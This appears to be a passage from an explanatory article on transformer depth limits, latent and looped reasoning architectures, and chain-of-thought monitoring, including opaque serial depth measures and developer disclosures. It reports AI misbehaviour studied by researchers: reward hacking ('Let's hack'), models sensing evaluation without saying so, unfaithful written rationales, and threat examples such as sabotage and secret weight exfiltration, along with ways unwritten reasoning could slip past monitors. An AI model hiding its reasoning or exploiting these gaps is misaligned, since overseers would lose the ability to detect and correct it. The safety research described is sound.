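Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", was introduced by Hao and colleagues in 2024 and feeds the last hidden vector back as the next input instead of choosing a token. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, while a token holds 17. Xu and Sato cite work showing that such a vector can encode several branches of a search at once, whereas a written chain would have to commit to one or list them all.

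Each vector adds one pass, just as a token does, so ten vectors give no more depth than ten tokens. *Ceiling of a Task* points out that a shallow circuit can still simulate any constant number of such steps. Xu and Sato prove that Coconut with $(\log n)^k$ steps can also solve every problem in TC^k, but the vectors must hold the values of many gates at once, so their width must grow polynomially with the input length, which no deployed model's width does.

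Recurrent-depth language models apply looping at a larger scale. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues explored one that repeats a block of layers to spend more computation on reasoning problems. GPT-6 Astra reportedly has a similar design, but its passes stay within TC^0 unless the number of repetitions keeps growing with prompt length.

### From one pass to a whole system

The TC^0 limit applies to a single forward pass of a transformer. A language model may run thousands of passes, and each one takes the tokens generated by earlier passes as input. With polynomially many tokens, such a system can solve every problem in P, including circuit evaluation and Horn satisfiability. The AI-written proofs of 2026, for example, took more than one pass to generate. So the limit does not show that language models cannot reason, even if many reasoning problems are outside TC^0.

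The TC^0 limit still formally applies when a model generates many tokens, because every product limits the length of its output. With a limit of 100,000 tokens, the number of passes is bounded by a constant. But for an 80-layer model, that constant allows a total depth of about 8 million layers, so we can infer almost nothing from the TC^0 limit about problems that fit in a prompt.

If TC^0 ≠ NC^1, no fixed number of tokens is enough for five-cup games of every length, and the simple method needs one token per swap. Each token requires its own forward pass, and these passes must run in order, so more hardware cannot run them all at once. Training a model to reason more briefly can remove wasted words, but Tomlinson and colleagues note that a fixed token limit must eventually fail on tasks where the number of tokens needed grows linearly with input length.

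Longer chains also have more chances for error. If a model gets each swap right 99.9% of the time and never corrects itself, it will get all 1,000 swaps right in about 37% of games. For satisfiability, even an error-free chain would have to grow faster than any polynomial unless P = NP, because an ordinary computer can simulate the process with only polynomial overhead.

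## What follows for reasoning that is not written down

When a task takes more serial steps than one forward pass provides, a transformer has to carry intermediate results in the tokens it writes, and people can read those tokens. This is one reason for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system flags signs of harmful intent in a model's written reasoning.

### Why some reasoning has to be written

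Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the most severe harms, such as sabotage or a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer, probably require planning. Planning needs working memory, a place to keep intermediate results. In a transformer, a long enough chain of serial steps has to use the written tokens as that memory, because nothing else carries a result from the top layers back to the bottom. They add that models learn from human text, so by default the models use words with their ordinary meanings.

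The architecture guarantees only that long chains of serial reasoning pass through the generated tokens. It is an empirical question how much serial reasoning harmful acts require, and whether the tokens mean what they appear to mean.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do so. A model that writes out the steps of 12 × 13 may be able to answer without them, in which case writing them is a habit that further training could change. But a model that has to track more swaps of five cups than its layers can handle must write out the steps. Monitors have caught models writing "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a training task, but Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this success is due to necessity.

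No one has proved that any particular harmful task needs more serial steps than a given model's forward pass provides. The evidence that more steps are necessary comes from tests in which models fail when they have to answer immediately.

### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a measure of how much serial computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps. They treat a model's whole run, including every token it generates, as one circuit and mark the points that people can interpret, such as the tokens. Each marked point is a function of earlier marked points, and the measure uses the shallowest circuit that computes each function. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth among these circuits.

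The gates work on numbers of fixed precision. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The circuit's size must be polynomial in the model's parameter count, which rules out giant lookup tables.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound from the network's own operations. Adding n numbers in a tree takes depth $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$. Their example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output:

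| Part | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply, apply max(0, x) | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add four numbers, apply max(0, x) | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add four numbers | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The total is 9. The same method gives these bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, where T is the number of tokens:

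| Model | Depth | At maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4370 + 8 \log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | $6036 + 10 \log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $8482 + 16 \log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $11322 + 20 \log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

Because these gates take at most two inputs, the depth grows with the length of the prompt, unlike the depth of a threshold circuit. Lengthening the prompt from 1,024 to 131,072 tokens adds only 140, or about 1%, to the largest model's depth.

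An automatic calculator does the same work in seconds, with results about 28% higher. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Part of the difference comes from the number of layers, since Gemma has 48 and the mixture-of-experts model has 28.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also derive how the depth grows for different designs. Here L is the number of layers, D is the width and K is the number of hidden vectors that a model feeds back:

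| Design | Opaque serial depth grows at most as |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes its reasoning | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Transformer that feeds back hidden vectors | $K L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Model with a lasting memory that people cannot read | No bound in terms of L, T and D |

The results depend heavily on which points count as interpretable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) replaces this judgment with a rule based on how developers built and trained the model. Tokens count if the model first learned to produce them by imitating text or other media that people understand. Developers must not have added new kinds of output, trained the model to use the tokens as a code for another kind of data, or adjusted the weights by passing gradients back through the tokens.

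Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change the result, even if it makes the text illegible. Developers can therefore calculate the depth before training, but the figure doesn't show whether the reasoning will stay readable. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and S tokens, it is roughly

$$L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

For GPT-3, with 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and 2,048 tokens, this gives a depth of 96 × (56 + 11 + 17) = 8,064. The 56 comes mostly from summing the products in matrix multiplications, so the depth is not a count of reasoning steps. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

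### Harmful choices that need little reasoning

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous actions may take little reasoning, especially as people entrust AI systems with more important tasks. For example, recognizing that a prompt looks like a test doesn't require a long calculation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which the activations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 indicated that it was being evaluated, although its output did not mention this.

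The necessity argument covers only harms that require long plans. Even then, a monitor may see only the harmless parts of the reasoning. But unwritten reasoning cannot build up from one token to the next without limit. In an ordinary transformer, a 10,000-token chain of thought has the same opaque serial depth as a single pass at the longest context.

Developers can partly test whether a harm requires a long plan. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that developers who rely on monitoring need to show that their models cannot cause catastrophes through single forward passes alone. This gets harder to show as models get better at answering immediately, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that such advances already cast doubt on the future of monitoring.

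GPT-6 Astra's system card gives some evidence about how monitoring changes when a model needs less text. OpenAI had a second model read Astra's reasoning and answer questions about what Astra had done. This monitor did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths. OpenAI attributes the decline mostly to shorter, less informative reasoning, and says that Astra seems to have both less tendency and less need to write its reasoning out. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote more.

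OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning inside unrelated text when a task requires that reasoning. This supports the necessity argument for hard tasks. Such tasks still exist. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports low scores on sudoku and KenKen when the model answers immediately. But the argument covers fewer tasks as models improve.

### How much fits into one pass

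TC^0 contains sorting, division and even functions that look random to any efficient observer, so a single pass can do work that no person could follow. This is consistent with the necessity argument, which limits the number of steps that depend on each other, not the total amount or complexity of computation.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give planning in Markov decision processes as an example of a task that seems to need many dependent steps. In these problems, an agent chooses a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that these problems are P-complete, so theorists expect that no circuit of logarithmic depth and polynomial size can solve them in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass.

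That inference is weaker for a particular model and plan. The theorem is about problems whose input size grows without limit, but a model may have enough layers to compute a short plan. Training can also do much of the search in advance, so the model only has to recognize the situation and recall what to do.

Past models may also have used their depth poorly, because Astra is much better than GPT-4 at answering competition problems immediately, even though OpenAI says it isn't much deeper. Sheffield and colleagues also note that developers can train a model to do in one pass what used to take it several written steps, without changing its opaque serial depth. They therefore recommend using the measure alongside direct tests of what models can do without writing, not instead of them.

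### Written results without written reasons

The depth limit requires the tokens to carry whatever later passes need, but it doesn't require them to explain the model's behavior. In the five-cup game, a model that writes the ball's position after each swap has to get the positions right. It could also write a sentence about why it is playing, but the calculation wouldn't depend on whether that sentence is true.

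OpenAI observed something similar in one of Astra's tests on health questions. Deliberately changing the prompt shifted the model's answers, but the rationale in its written reasoning looked independent of the change. Korbak and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers could gradually make the written reasoning less legible.

Korbak and colleagues reply that written reasoning can be useful without being complete. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and final outputs. To check readability, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having someone read the text and answer questions about the model's reasoning to which the researchers already know the answers. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes tests that need fewer resources and measure whether the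 text is legible and how much of the reasoning it covers.

Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports improvements both in models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor and in models where it had not. It is still unclear whether the gains survive further training.

Another approach is to read the activations directly. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method, one copy of the model describes an activation vector in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward faithful or readable descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as training went on. In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* described internal patterns in Claude that are each linked to a word and can be active when Claude doesn't write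 that word. These methods could reveal some of the reasoning that a model can do within the depth limit without writing it down.

### Architectures that remove the bottleneck

Korbak and colleagues recognize that their argument no longer holds if a model feeds hidden vectors back into itself. By Sheffield and colleagues' formula, 1,000 such steps would raise the depth of a GPT-3-sized model from about 8,000 to about 8 million.

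Looping has a smaller effect when the layers are repeated only a few times. Sheffield and colleagues point out that 60 layers run twice have about the same depth as 120 ordinary layers. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka argues that looping doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, because it adds computation before the next token just as ordinary layers do. A looped model may need to write less, but Raschka notes that a larger model might too.

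Critics of Astra's reported looped design worry more about future models than about Astra itself. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes the number of loops as something a developer could easily increase under competitive pressure. Several experts told Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, that they feared OpenAI would set a precedent for other companies to extend. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but that could still be a substantial change. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could have two or three times the depth of OpenAI's previous models, because those may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4.

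A limit on loops per token doesn't always limit the total depth. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* considers a model that runs up to ten loops per token but has only five memory slots for their keys and values. The sixth loop overwrites the first loop's slot, so the first loop at the next token can read a result from the sixth. The longest chain of unwritten computation can then grow by about five loops with each token. Assessing a looped model therefore requires tracing which results each loop can read, as well as counting the loops.

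### What developers have said

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which Pachocki co-wrote, recommends that developers evaluate how well monitors can use their models' reasoning, publish the results and take them into account in decisions about training, architecture and deployment. Its authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, but the paper represents the authors' own views.

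OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* calls on researchers across the industry to help keep monitoring working as models scale. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes AI systems as a "black box" whose reasoning people often cannot understand, and says that models trained to reason in writing change this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind state the goal as high serial depth but low opaque serial depth.

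OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. It calls preserving readable reasoning "a core goal of the research program" and says that auditors also need methods that look beyond the chain of thought. In the system card, OpenAI promises not to let monitorability fall below a limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations. Kahn reports that Pachocki said monitoring could become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and that OpenAI researchers said the company had restricted looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible.

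Outside researchers want more of this information to be public. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to share evidence about how their architectures and training methods affect monitoring. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much access to the reasoning helps them. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four. Constantin writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that, under the EU's code of practice, the evaluations Pachocki and coauthors requested in 2025 become a filing to the AI Office.
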